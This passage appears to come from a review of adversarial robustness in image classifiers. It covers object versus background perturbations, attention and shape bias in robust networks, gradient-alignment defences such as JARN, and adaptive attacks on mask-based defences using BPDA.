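The background mattered less on CIFAR-10, where objects fill more of the picture. When Rothberg and colleagues perturbed only the area outside the middle of each image, accuracy fell from 95.17% to 59.26%. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

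Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared foreground and background directly in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*. They separated each image into the two regions, then searched one region at a time for a single pixel whose change would alter the label. They found such pixels in both regions, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the foreground was far more vulnerable. The attack could change its one pixel by any amount, so the result may not carry over to small changes across many pixels. Still, it suggests that Luo and colleagues were right that the object is the easier target, although attacking the background alone can also succeed.

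Attacks restricted to the object also work. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, located the important region with Grad-CAM, which extends the class activation map to more kinds of network. Grad-CAM replaces the weight $w_k^c$ with the average gradient of the class score with respect to map *k*, and sets negative totals to zero. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, blacking out everything except this region lowered accuracy by no more than 3%, while blacking out the region itself lowered it by at least 60%.

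An attack that perturbed only this region succeeded 99.89% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.80% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 attack changed about 76% of the values in an image, so the region was not small. Qian and colleagues reported a lower success rate for PGD on CIFAR-10, 93.18% at a budget of 16/255, but their PGD was probably weak. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *FGAA* that a network of the same design had 0% accuracy under PGD at half that budget. Staying within the region therefore reduces the attacker's success rate little, but it may not increase it either.

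Adversarial training helped only partly. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at 8/255, the regional attack still succeeded 77.39% of the time, compared with 57.57% for PGD. The regional attack had no fixed limit per pixel, so it could exceed the budget used in training.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, also found that perturbing the background is less useful than perturbing the salient object. Their attack divides the object into superpixels (small patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and changes every pixel in a patch by the same amount. Such broad changes are harder to smooth away than fine noise, and the attack survived image-processing defences much better than earlier attacks. *Saliency Attack* (2022) restricts a black-box attack to the salient region, then repeatedly narrows the perturbation to smaller parts of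 that region.

Removing the background therefore blocks attacks that would have succeeded, but leaves the more vulnerable region open to attack. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises a separate concern about backgrounds. People look mainly at the object, so an attacker who only needs to avoid suspicion might change the background more than a uniform budget allows.

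### Why some perturbations spread and others gather

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018) wrote in *FineFool* that perturbations gather near the object, especially along its contour. Prakash and colleagues found spread-out perturbations instead, but much of the difference comes from how each attack measures the size of a perturbation. Luo and colleagues saw L-BFGS perturbations concentrate on the object and FGSM perturbations spread across the picture, on the same images.

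The linear classifier shows why. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the strongest attack is FGSM, which changes every pixel with a non-zero weight by the full budget, however little it matters. Under an ℓ2 limit, the strongest perturbation for a score *w* · *x* is

$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\frac{w_i}{\|w\|_2}$$

Each pixel now changes in proportion to its weight, so the perturbation is effectively a picture of the gradient.

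In the earlier example, the object covers a quarter of the image, and its weights are four times as large as the background's. The ℓ∞ attack changes all pixels equally, so three quarters of the perturbation falls on the background, but the object still accounts for 57% of the drop in the score. The ℓ2 attack changes each object pixel four times as much as each background pixel, and the object then accounts for 84% of the drop. A perturbation can therefore be spread evenly and still lower the score mostly through the object's pixels, as Luo and colleagues found with FGSM.

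Prakash and colleagues noted that the spreading is strongest for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, because leaving pixels unchanged does little to help meet that limit. But their averages also included L-BFGS and another attack that minimises the ℓ2 norm, so the choice of norm cannot fully explain the spreading. Averaging probably explains the rest. They combined perturbations from many photographs, in which objects have different shapes and positions, and this would blur any contour, whereas Chen and colleagues looked at individual images.

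Where a perturbation falls also depends on how its size is measured. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared the ℓ2 norm with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Penalising LPIPS put more of the perturbation on the background than penalising the ℓ2 norm did. The location of a perturbation therefore reflects the attacker's goal as well as the network's weaknesses, and an adaptive attacker can tailor that goal to the defence.

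### An attack on contours

Chen and colleagues explained the contour pattern by how strongly different parts of an image activate a network's filters. Contours activate them strongly, but a plain background barely does, so little gradient flows back to its pixels. Their attack, FineFool, strengthens this tendency by multiplying the gradient at each pixel by an attention weight.

The weights come from an early layer of the attacked network, whose filters respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Let *I* be the image, with one row for each of the three colours and one column for each pixel. Let *F* be the early layer's maps, enlarged to the size of the image, with one row per map. The attack computes

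$$W_c = \mathrm{softmax}\big(I F^{\mathsf T}\big) \qquad\qquad W_p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{3} (W_c F)_r \odot I_r\Big)$$

The channel weights $W_c$ measure how closely each map matches each colour of the image, and so decide how much each map counts. The combined maps are then multiplied by the image pixel by pixel (⊙) and added over the three colours *r*, which gives one weight per pixel, $W_p$. At each step, the attack adds the weighted gradient to a running total and moves the image in that direction:

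$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + W_p \odot \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1} \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, g_{t+1}$$

Here *J* is the attack's loss, μ sets how much of the earlier direction to keep, and α is the step size. The formulas give pixels a high weight where the image values and the filter responses are both large. This favours contours only because early filters respond to them.

Chen and colleagues tested FineFool on 5,000 ImageNet images and three undefended networks. It succeeded on 97.3% to 99.9% of images, about as often as the best existing attacks, and its perturbations were usually slightly smaller. On Inception-v3, their average ℓ2 norm was 32.1, compared with 33.0 for Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2-minimising attack (C&W) and 34.3 for MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM while keeping a running total of gradients.

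The difference was larger with a filter in front of Inception-v3. The filter was either a mild Gaussian blur or an image-transformation defence from earlier work. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Blur | Image transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 54.4% | 29.0% |
| C&W | 96.0% | 52.3% | 32.9% |
| FineFool | 99.9% | 55.3% | 58.6% |

Chen and colleagues argued that a defence that filters the image can't remove a perturbation lying along an object's contour without damaging the contour, which the classifier needs. In their view, FineFool still worked after the transformation because the basic contours survived, but lost its advantage after blurring because the blur destroyed them.

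The experiment supports only the first half of this argument. Showing that removing the perturbation also harms classification would require accuracy on clean images with each filter in place, but the results table covers only attacked images. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because with the filters in place, FineFool's success rate and the network's accuracy add up to 109% for the transformation and 121% for the blur. Measured by accuracy, FineFool's lead over MI-FGSM against the transformation is about 21 points, not 30.

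The paper calls these attacks white-box, but it does not describe computing gradients through the filters, so the attacks appear not to have taken the defences into account. An adaptive attack would probably have done better against both. The paper does not compare the defences with an adversarially trained network. Some of the same researchers later worked on RCA-SOC, a defence that uses object contours.

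### Attention maps before and after an attack

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018) made the most detailed case that attacks work by disturbing attention, in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*. By attention they meant a Grad-CAM map, as the paper's later version, *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, states explicitly. They attacked each of the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that Inception-v3 classified correctly, using one FGSM-like step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The attack changed the predicted label of 74.1% of the images.

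Before the attack, attention matched the object's location less closely in images where the attack later succeeded (an average score of 0.647) than in images that resisted (0.701). The score compares the object's box with the strongest part of the attention map, taken over an equal area. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 images that scored below 0.5, which implies a rate of about 72.5% for the rest.

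Incomplete attention is therefore associated with vulnerability, but the link is modest and could have other causes, such as object size. If a box covers 80% of the picture, any other region of the same size must score at least 0.6, so only smaller objects can score low, and these may be easier to attack for unrelated reasons. Confidence does not explain the link in any simple way, since among the low-scoring images, the network's average confidence in the correct label was higher for those where the attack succeeded (0.894) than for those where it failed (0.794).

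Next, Wu and colleagues used the same overlap score to compare each image's attention maps before and after the attack. They also repeated the attack for two more rounds.

| Rounds of attack | Images misclassified | Map overlap, misclassified images | Map overlap, images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1% | 0.451 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.277 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 98.1% | 0.209 | 0.547 |

Wu and colleagues found that attention moved further when an attack succeeded than when it failed, whether they compared the five or the thirty strongest cells in the attention map's 8-by-8 grid. They also reported that successful attacks scattered attention into separate patches, but they judged this from example images rather than measuring it. A second way of mapping attention gave consistent results. They suggested that perturbations mislead a network by diverting its attention, which is the idea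 behind their training penalties.

### Symptom or cause

The maps would probably change in this way even if attention played no part in the error, because each class has its own map and Wu and colleagues treated attention as support for the network's most confident answer. In one of their examples, a successful attack changed "trashcan" to "coffeepot", so they compared maps for two different classes. When an attack fails, both maps are for the same class, so they overlap more.

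Prakash and colleagues faced this problem when they needed a map that an attack would not disrupt. They found that attacks usually leave the network's other leading classes in place, and that 38% of the time the new label was the second-ranked class for the clean image. They therefore averaged the maps of the top five classes, halving the weight at each rank. If this average still locates the object, the network has retained information about where it is. Luo and colleagues also observed that saliency maps stayed stable under attack, although their attacks were not designed to disrupt the maps.

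Attention can also shift in images that the model still classifies correctly. For Inception-v3, these images had an average overlap of only 0.547 after three rounds. Between the second and third rounds, the share of misclassified images hardly rose, but the overlap in those images kept falling. This suggests that overlap partly measures how strong the perturbation is.

A network's accuracy can also fall while its attention map stays roughly in place. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) describes a network trained to resist perturbations while learning new classes from a few examples. Its accuracy fell as the perturbation budget rose from 0.05 to 0.15, but its Grad-CAM maps barely moved on the example images. *IAP* (2025) tested nearly invisible patches that cause misclassification. The strongest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in more than 70% of attacked images for every network except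 ResNet-50, for which the figure was 53.7%. The strongest point therefore often missed the pixels that had caused the error. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM only as a visual aid and warns that it does not establish causal contribution.

Attacks that target the attention heat map directly give better evidence that shifts in attention cause errors. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, tried several losses based on the heat map for the correct class. One suppresses the map's total strength. Another, the distract loss, pushes the map's shape as far as possible from its shape on the clean image, without optimising for a wrong label. Every loss fooled the attacked network, ResNet-50, nearly 100% of the time, so moving attention away from the object was apparently enough to cause errors.

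Even this experiment does not isolate attention, because the attack can only move the map by changing pixels, which also alters the features the network uses to compute its scores. The experiment does show that attention is a useful target. The complete method, Attack on Attention, combines a heat-map loss with ordinary cross-entropy. Its perturbations, computed on ResNet-50, also fooled DenseNet-121 78.7% of the time and NASNet-Large 41.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% and 28.4% for PGD.

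Chen, He and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between different networks' heat maps. They used the method to build DAmageNet, a set of 50,000 attacked images. All 13 ordinary networks they tested misclassified more than 85% of the images. Most networks with defences or adversarial training still misclassified more than 70%, although the perturbations were not designed for those networks.

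A more recent measurement looks at features instead of locations. Kuang and colleagues defined the overlap ratio between a clean image *x* and its attacked version *x′* as

$$\mathrm{OR}(x, x') = \frac{|A(x)\cap A(x')|}{|A(x)\cup A(x')|}$$

Here *A*(*x*) is the set of active channels in one layer. A channel is the map that one filter produces, and it is active if its average value is at least 13.5% of the highest channel average in that layer. In a CIFAR-10 network attacked with twenty steps of PGD, adversarial training nearly doubled the overlap in the layer before the output. Kuang and colleagues reported that, across ten training methods, more similar activations were associated with higher robust accuracy.

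This correlation has the same weakness as the one for attention maps. The network computes its class scores directly from this layer, so an attack cannot change the label without changing the layer's values. The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so one would expect a low overlap.

The comparison between defences is no clearer. FGAA, which Kuang and colleagues proposed, rescales individual feature values and had high overlap on every measure. CAS, an older defence, suppresses whole channels. CAS matched clean and attacked images better by location, while FGAA matched them better by channel. FGAA had the higher robust accuracy under PGD, 62.2% against 46.6%. But when an adaptive attack targeted the first module that each defence adds, FGAA fell to 40.9% and CAS to 43.4%. Adversarial training alone scored at least 45.5% under PGD in the same study.

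## Whether robust networks rely more on shape and objects

If relying on the object makes a network robust, robust networks should rely on objects more than ordinary ones do. Several studies have tested this by comparing the two kinds of network. Later experiments gave networks some of the traits of robust networks without adversarial training, and measured whether they became robust.

### Measuring shape bias

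The usual test of shape bias uses the images with conflicting shape and texture from Geirhos and colleagues, who made them with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another. The score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

If a network classifies 40 images by shape, 30 by texture and 30 as something else, its shape bias is 40/70, or 0.57. People average 0.96. The score leaves out images classified as something else, so a network with 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 misses would still score 0.80. The objection that these images favour texture matters less when comparing networks, because every network is tested on the same images.

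Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with more shape bias were more robust to many kinds of image distortion. Those distortions weren't designed to fool a particular network, so the finding doesn't show whether shape bias also helps against adversarial attacks.

### What adversarial training changes

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained eleven networks of the same design on each of three datasets. They trained nine adversarially, with different attacks and budgets, and one normally. The eleventh was a control, an ordinary network that they undertrained so that its clean accuracy was about as low as that of the adversarially trained networks. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255.

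They then altered the test images to damage either texture or shape. Restyling replaced the textures with those of paintings. Saturation pushed every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which left strong contours and little surface detail. Shuffling cut each image into a grid of patches and rearranged them, which kept local texture but broke up the outline. The table gives results for Caltech-256, a set of about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories. The last three columns count only images that the network classified correctly before the change.

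| Training | Robust accuracy | Restyled | Saturated | Shuffled, 4 by 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 51.50% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 0% | 9.75% | 23.08% | 33.41% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 1.70% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 35.03% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 31.16% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 20.14% |

Adversarial training made networks less sensitive to lost texture and more sensitive to broken shapes. The comparison with the undertrained network rules out low clean accuracy as the explanation, at least for the restyled and saturated images.

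However, networks that made more use of shape were not always more robust. The network trained at 1/255 had almost no robustness at 8/255, yet it did slightly better on restyled images than the most robust network in the table. The contrast was sharper on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A network trained there against FGSM at 4/255 scored 20.22% on restyled images, compared with 7.25% for the ordinary network, but its robust accuracy was only 0.13%.

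Robust networks may also be relying on coarse patterns more than on shape itself. Zhang and Zhu filtered the Caltech-256 images to keep only gradual changes in brightness and colour, and an adversarially trained network classified 71.1% of them correctly, compared with 15.8% for an ordinary network. When they kept only fine detail, the adversarially trained network scored 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%. Removing fine detail damages textures more than outlines, so a network that relies on coarse patterns will look shape-biased even if it has no special mechanism for outlines.

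*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) partly supports this reading. Robust networks had more shape bias overall, but their hidden units detected simple, low-level features and were not strongly tuned to either shape or texture.

### Shape bias with the architecture held fixed

Zhang and Zhu compared mostly adversarially trained networks, so their results cannot show whether shape bias predicts robustness in general. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared a more varied set of 48 ImageNet networks. All were ResNet-50s, because architecture affects both robustness and shape bias and could create a misleading correlation between them. The networks differed only in their training, which included adversarial training, heavy distortion of the training images, self-supervised learning and newer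 general-purpose recipes.

They attacked each network directly with 40 steps of PGD. The budget was only 0.5/255, since ordinary networks fail almost completely at larger ones. These seven networks show the range of results:

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.15% | 18.39% |
| Restyled images only | 0.81 | 60.18% | 12.33% |
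| Heavily distorted images (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 0.52 | 75.80% | 40.40% |
| Newer recipe from the TorchVision library | 0.17 | 80.34% | 39.90% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5/255 | 0.37 | 73.74% | 65.11% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.09% | 65.25% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.53% | 52.57% |

The network trained only on restyled images had the strongest shape bias in the table and was the easiest to attack. The TorchVision network relied on texture even more than the ordinary network did, but was more than twice as accurate under attack. Among the networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack.

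Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5 and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper suggested that a balance of shape and texture might work best, but lower clean accuracy is a simpler explanation. The network trained at 8/255 was more shape-biased than the one trained at 0.5/255, and it kept 96% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 88%. It scored lower under attack only because it classified fewer clean images correctly.

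The attack was also less thorough than one might expect from 40 steps. Each step was 2/255, four times the budget, so every step with a non-zero gradient moved a pixel value to one edge of its permitted range, and the attack could not try the values in between. A finer search might lower some of these figures. It is unlikely to improve the result for the restyled-image network, which scored only 12.33% even against this less thorough attack.

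Reliance on coarse patterns predicted robustness better than shape bias did, but neither was enough to make a network robust. Gavrikov and Keuper measured this reliance as accuracy on images stripped of fine detail, divided by clean accuracy. The ordinary network scored 0.63 and the restyled-image network only 0.56, consistent with its poor robustness. The adversarially trained networks in the table scored between 0.73 and 0.78. The network trained on heavily distorted images had the highest score, 0.84, but was far less robust than the adversarially trained networks.

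### Features that classes share

Comparing stages of a single training run controls for even more than comparing networks with the same architecture. This is informative for adversarial training because, after a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, tracked which features a network used as this happened. A cross-class feature is one that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To detect such sharing, they split a class score into the contributions of the features in the network's last internal layer, and averaged these contributions over attacked test images of that class. This gives each class *i* a list of numbers, $A_i$. They compared the lists using the cosine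 of the angle between them, which is 1 when two classes draw on the same features in the same proportions, and added up the positive values:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j} \max\!\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2},\;0\right)$$

For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, the total similarity across the 90 ordered pairs of classes was 25.6 when the network was most robust, with a robust accuracy of 47.8%. By the end of training, the total had dropped to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. The average similarity per pair therefore fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. The same decline appeared on two other datasets, with a transformer architecture, and under an ℓ2 budget.

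Wei and colleagues explain the decline with a model of three classes, in which each class has one unique feature and shares one with each of the other two. Using a shared feature always makes the network more likely to choose the correct class under attack, but it also raises the score of another class, which the training loss penalises. Above a certain training budget, the loss is lowest when the network drops the shared features, although they would have helped on new images.

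Feature sharing is less closely linked to robustness than the comparison of two stages suggests. After ten passes through the training images, the network shared more features than the final network, with a similarity total of 16.7, but was less robust, with a robust accuracy of 36.9%. Sharing may help without being the main source of robustness.

A defence that keeps only the parts most typical of a class could discard evidence that makes the classifier harder to fool. Attention maps from the final network often highlighted one distinctive part, such as a car's roof or a deer's antlers, whereas the earlier, more robust network had used more of the object. These were selected examples, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that many images show no clear pattern of this kind.

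### What a correlation can settle

The restyled-image network shows that a strong shape bias is not enough for robustness. The comparisons cannot rule out that a very robust network needs some shape bias, because adversarial training produced all the most robust networks and also raised their shape bias.

These results also don't explain why adversarially trained networks are both more robust and more reliant on shape. Relying on shape might contribute to the robustness, or adversarial training might produce both separately. The second explanation is plausible because most of the contrast in photographs is in coarse patterns. A small perturbation can erase a faint texture more easily than a strong difference between light and dark regions. Training against small perturbations should therefore push a network towards coarse patterns, and so towards outlines, whether or not outlines are useful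 in themselves. Gavrikov and Keuper add that their adversarially trained networks all used the same settings apart from the attack, so a trend among them may not hold more widely.

To test whether a trait causes robustness, an experimenter has to give a network that trait without adversarial training and then attack the network. The most direct attempts have involved input gradients.

### Why robust networks have gradients that resemble the image

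The input gradient of an adversarially trained network often looks like a rough sketch of the object, while that of an ordinary network usually looks like noise. Zhang and Zhu averaged the gradients over 100 noisy copies of each image and found that, in adversarially trained networks, they were concentrated along contours.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a geometric explanation. For a linear classifier with the score *w* · *x*, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label has size

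$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\phi|$$

where φ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the input gradient, so the classifier is most robust when its gradient points in the same direction as the image. If an image has a norm of 30, which is typical for CIFAR-10, an angle of 89° gives a distance of about 0.52. At 80° the distance is about 5.2. The gradient is still nearly perpendicular to the image, but the classifier can withstand a perturbation ten times as large.

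Most image networks are linear in small regions, with constant terms that come from their internal offsets. The gap between the scores of the predicted class and its nearest rival can then be written as *g* · *x* + β, where *g* is the gradient of the gap and β collects the constants. Etmann and colleagues derived the bound

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{|g\cdot x + \beta|}{\|g\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{|g\cdot x|}{\|g\|_2} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}$$

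The left side estimates the distance to the nearest error, and the first term on the right is the alignment between gradient and image. If the constants are small, a robust network must have an aligned gradient, but an aligned gradient does not guarantee robustness, because *g* · *x* and β can cancel. For example, if the gradient has norm 1, *g* · *x* = 10 and β = −9.5, the alignment is 10 but the distance is only 0.5.

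To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, which makes them more robust without training on attacked images. They varied the penalty's strength and measured how large an ℓ2 perturbation several attacks needed to fool each network. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

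For individual images, however, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet, where the networks are much less linear. A clear gradient on one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the photograph is hard to attack.

Other forms of robust training also produce such gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared input gradients with the direction that makes an image more probable among real images. The resemblance was strongest at an intermediate level of robustness, but weaker in excessively robust networks.

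### Training gradients to look like images

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, tested the converse, that a network trained to have image-like gradients would become robust. Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In JARN, the classifier's own input gradient plays the part of the generated image. At each training step, a small adaptor layer adjusts the gradient's colours and scale, and the discriminator judges whether the result is a real photograph. The classifier's weights then change to lower the loss

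$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is lower when the gradient fools the discriminator, and λ sets how much this counts. JARN adds random noise to the training images but uses no attacked ones. It took 217 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 704 for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

Chan and colleagues attacked each finished network with PGD at 8/255. JARN changes only the weights, so these attacks took the defence into account.

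| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| JARN with one-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

JARN was more robust than noise alone, but after 20 attack steps its accuracy was 15.5%, about 30 points below that of adversarial training. Doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 nearly halved JARN's accuracy, while adversarial training lost only 1.4 points, so a longer attack would probably lower JARN's accuracy further.

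Croce and Hein (2020) confirmed this by re-testing dozens of published defences with their new attack, AutoAttack. At the same budget, JARN's accuracy fell from the reported 15.5% to below 1%, while the best adversarially trained network now scores about 75%.

Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking JARN with perturbations made on other networks. These did less damage than direct attacks, which they took as evidence that JARN did not mask its gradients. But perturbations made on a second JARN network, trained from a different starting point, reduced accuracy to 17.4%, almost as low as the 15.5% under direct attack. Full access to the target network helped the attacker very little, which hints that the direct attack was too weak.

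The combination of JARN with one-step adversarial training is harder to judge. One-step training alone scored 0.01% after 20 steps, so JARN's additions clearly mattered. But they included random noise as well as the gradient loss, and the comparison has no network trained with one-step training and noise but not the gradient loss.

JARN also shows that a gradient can resemble an image without picking out the object. Chan and colleagues noticed that the adversarially trained network's gradients were concentrated in small regions around the object, while JARN's covered much more of the picture. The discriminator rewards a gradient for looking like a whole photograph, including the background.

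### Gradients that point towards a class

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reached a more favourable answer using a different definition of a good gradient. In their account, a gradient matches human perception if following it towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. Their loss compares the gradient of every class score $S_c$ with a target direction *g*(*x*, *c*):

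$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x S_c(x),\, g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

The simplest targets point from the current image towards a representative of class *c*, which can be one training image, the average of the class's training images, or the most similar image from a sample of the class. A more elaborate version takes the directions from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. None of these targets requires attacked images.

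Ganz and colleagues reported robustness comparable to adversarial training, and better results with little training data or with transformers trained from scratch. Closer alignment was associated with greater robustness. Adding the loss to existing adversarial training methods raised robust accuracy by up to 2.24 points against attacks of the kinds used in training and up to 5.25 points against other kinds.

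The targets probably explain much of the difference from JARN. Suppose each class has a fixed representative $r_c$ and the network matches the target $r_c - x$ exactly, in length as well as direction. Its scores must then be

$$S_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - r_c\|_2^2 + b_c$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. If the constants are equal, the network chooses the class whose representative is closest to the image. This is a crude classifier, but it depends on broad differences between classes that a small perturbation cannot easily reverse. The real loss fixes only the directions and competes with the classification loss, so a trained network has more freedom. Even so, the targets tell the network which changes should matter for each class.

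JARN's target contains no information that would separate a cat from a dog. If the gradient of the loss equalled the image, the loss near that image would be ½‖*x*‖² plus a constant, so brightening the picture would raise the loss whatever the object was. The adaptor layer weakens the constraint further, since the gradient only has to look like a photograph after the layer adjusts it.

On this reading, the gains that Ganz and colleagues found come from teaching the network robust differences between classes, and the recognisable gradients are partly a by-product. A useful control would be to train a network on natural-looking targets that point towards the wrong classes. If recognisable gradients were the cause of robustness, that network should become robust too.

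## How defences are tested against attackers who know them

Like many other defences, JARN lost nearly all its reported robustness under a stronger attack. The original evaluations of such defences often used attacks suited to ordinary networks but not to the defended ones.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, and stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on the complete defence. The hard parts are getting a useful gradient and choosing what to maximise.

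### The gradient through a mask

When a defence computes its mask from the image, the classifier receives

$$z = x \odot m(x)$$

where each mask value $m_i(x)$ can now lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked image *z*. As with the linear classifier, changing a pixel affects both the value that passes through the mask and the mask itself. The chain rule adds the two effects:

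$$\nabla_x L = m \odot g + J_m^{\mathsf T}\,(x \odot g), \qquad (J_m)_{ij} = \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The product $x_i g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the mask lets more of pixel *i* through. The Jacobian $J_m$ describes how each mask value changes with each pixel, so the second term shows which pixels to change to move the mask in a harmful direction.

An attacker who treats the mask as fixed gets only the first term, which is zero wherever the mask is zero, so the attack does not change the removed background. But the mask may depend heavily on the background, because a saliency model has to compare an object with its surroundings to identify what stands out.

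Suppose an object has a uniform brightness of 0.6, the background has an average brightness *b* of 0.4, and the mask keeps pixels that are clearly brighter than the background:

$$m_i = \sigma\big(40\,(x_i - b - 0.1)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The mask is about 0.98 on the object and 0.02 on a typical background pixel. Suppose the score for the correct class is proportional to the total masked brightness of the object, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255. An attacker who treats the mask as fixed darkens the object, which lowers the score by about 9%. An attacker who also accounts for how the mask changes with the image brightens the whole background as well. The object then stands out less, so the mask lets less of it through, and the score falls by about 21%. Most of the extra damage comes from changes to background pixels, even though the mask almost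 completely removes those pixels from the classifier's input.

Standard software computes both terms automatically if the mask and the classifier run as one differentiable program. A tester can still accidentally lose the second term, for example by computing the masks in advance or switching off gradients in the saliency model.

### Steps without a usable gradient

Many masks keep a pixel if its saliency $s_i(x)$ exceeds a threshold *t* and remove it otherwise. The derivative of this step function is zero except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The second term therefore disappears from the computed gradient, even though the attacker can still change the mask.

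Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a general solution called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real defence to get its output. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves in roughly the same way. For a thresholded mask, a natural substitute is

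$$\tilde m_i = \sigma\big(k\,(s_i(x) - t)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde m_i}{\partial s_i} = k\,\tilde m_i\,(1-\tilde m_i)$$

The derivative is largest near the threshold, where a small change can flip the mask. The constant *k* sets how wide that region is.

If a step returns something close to its input, as a mild blur or a noise filter does, the substitute can be even simpler. Writing *h* for the filter and *f* for the classifier, the attacker pretends during the gradient calculation that *h* changes nothing:

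$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = h(x)}$$

Athalye and Carlini used BPDA on Pixel Deflection, treating its pixel replacement as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients. This approximation would be a poor choice for an edge detector, because an edge map looks very different from the original photograph. A smooth version of the edge detector would be a better substitute.

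BPDA has to keep the defence's real step in the forward calculation and use the substitute only when calculating gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both directions made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

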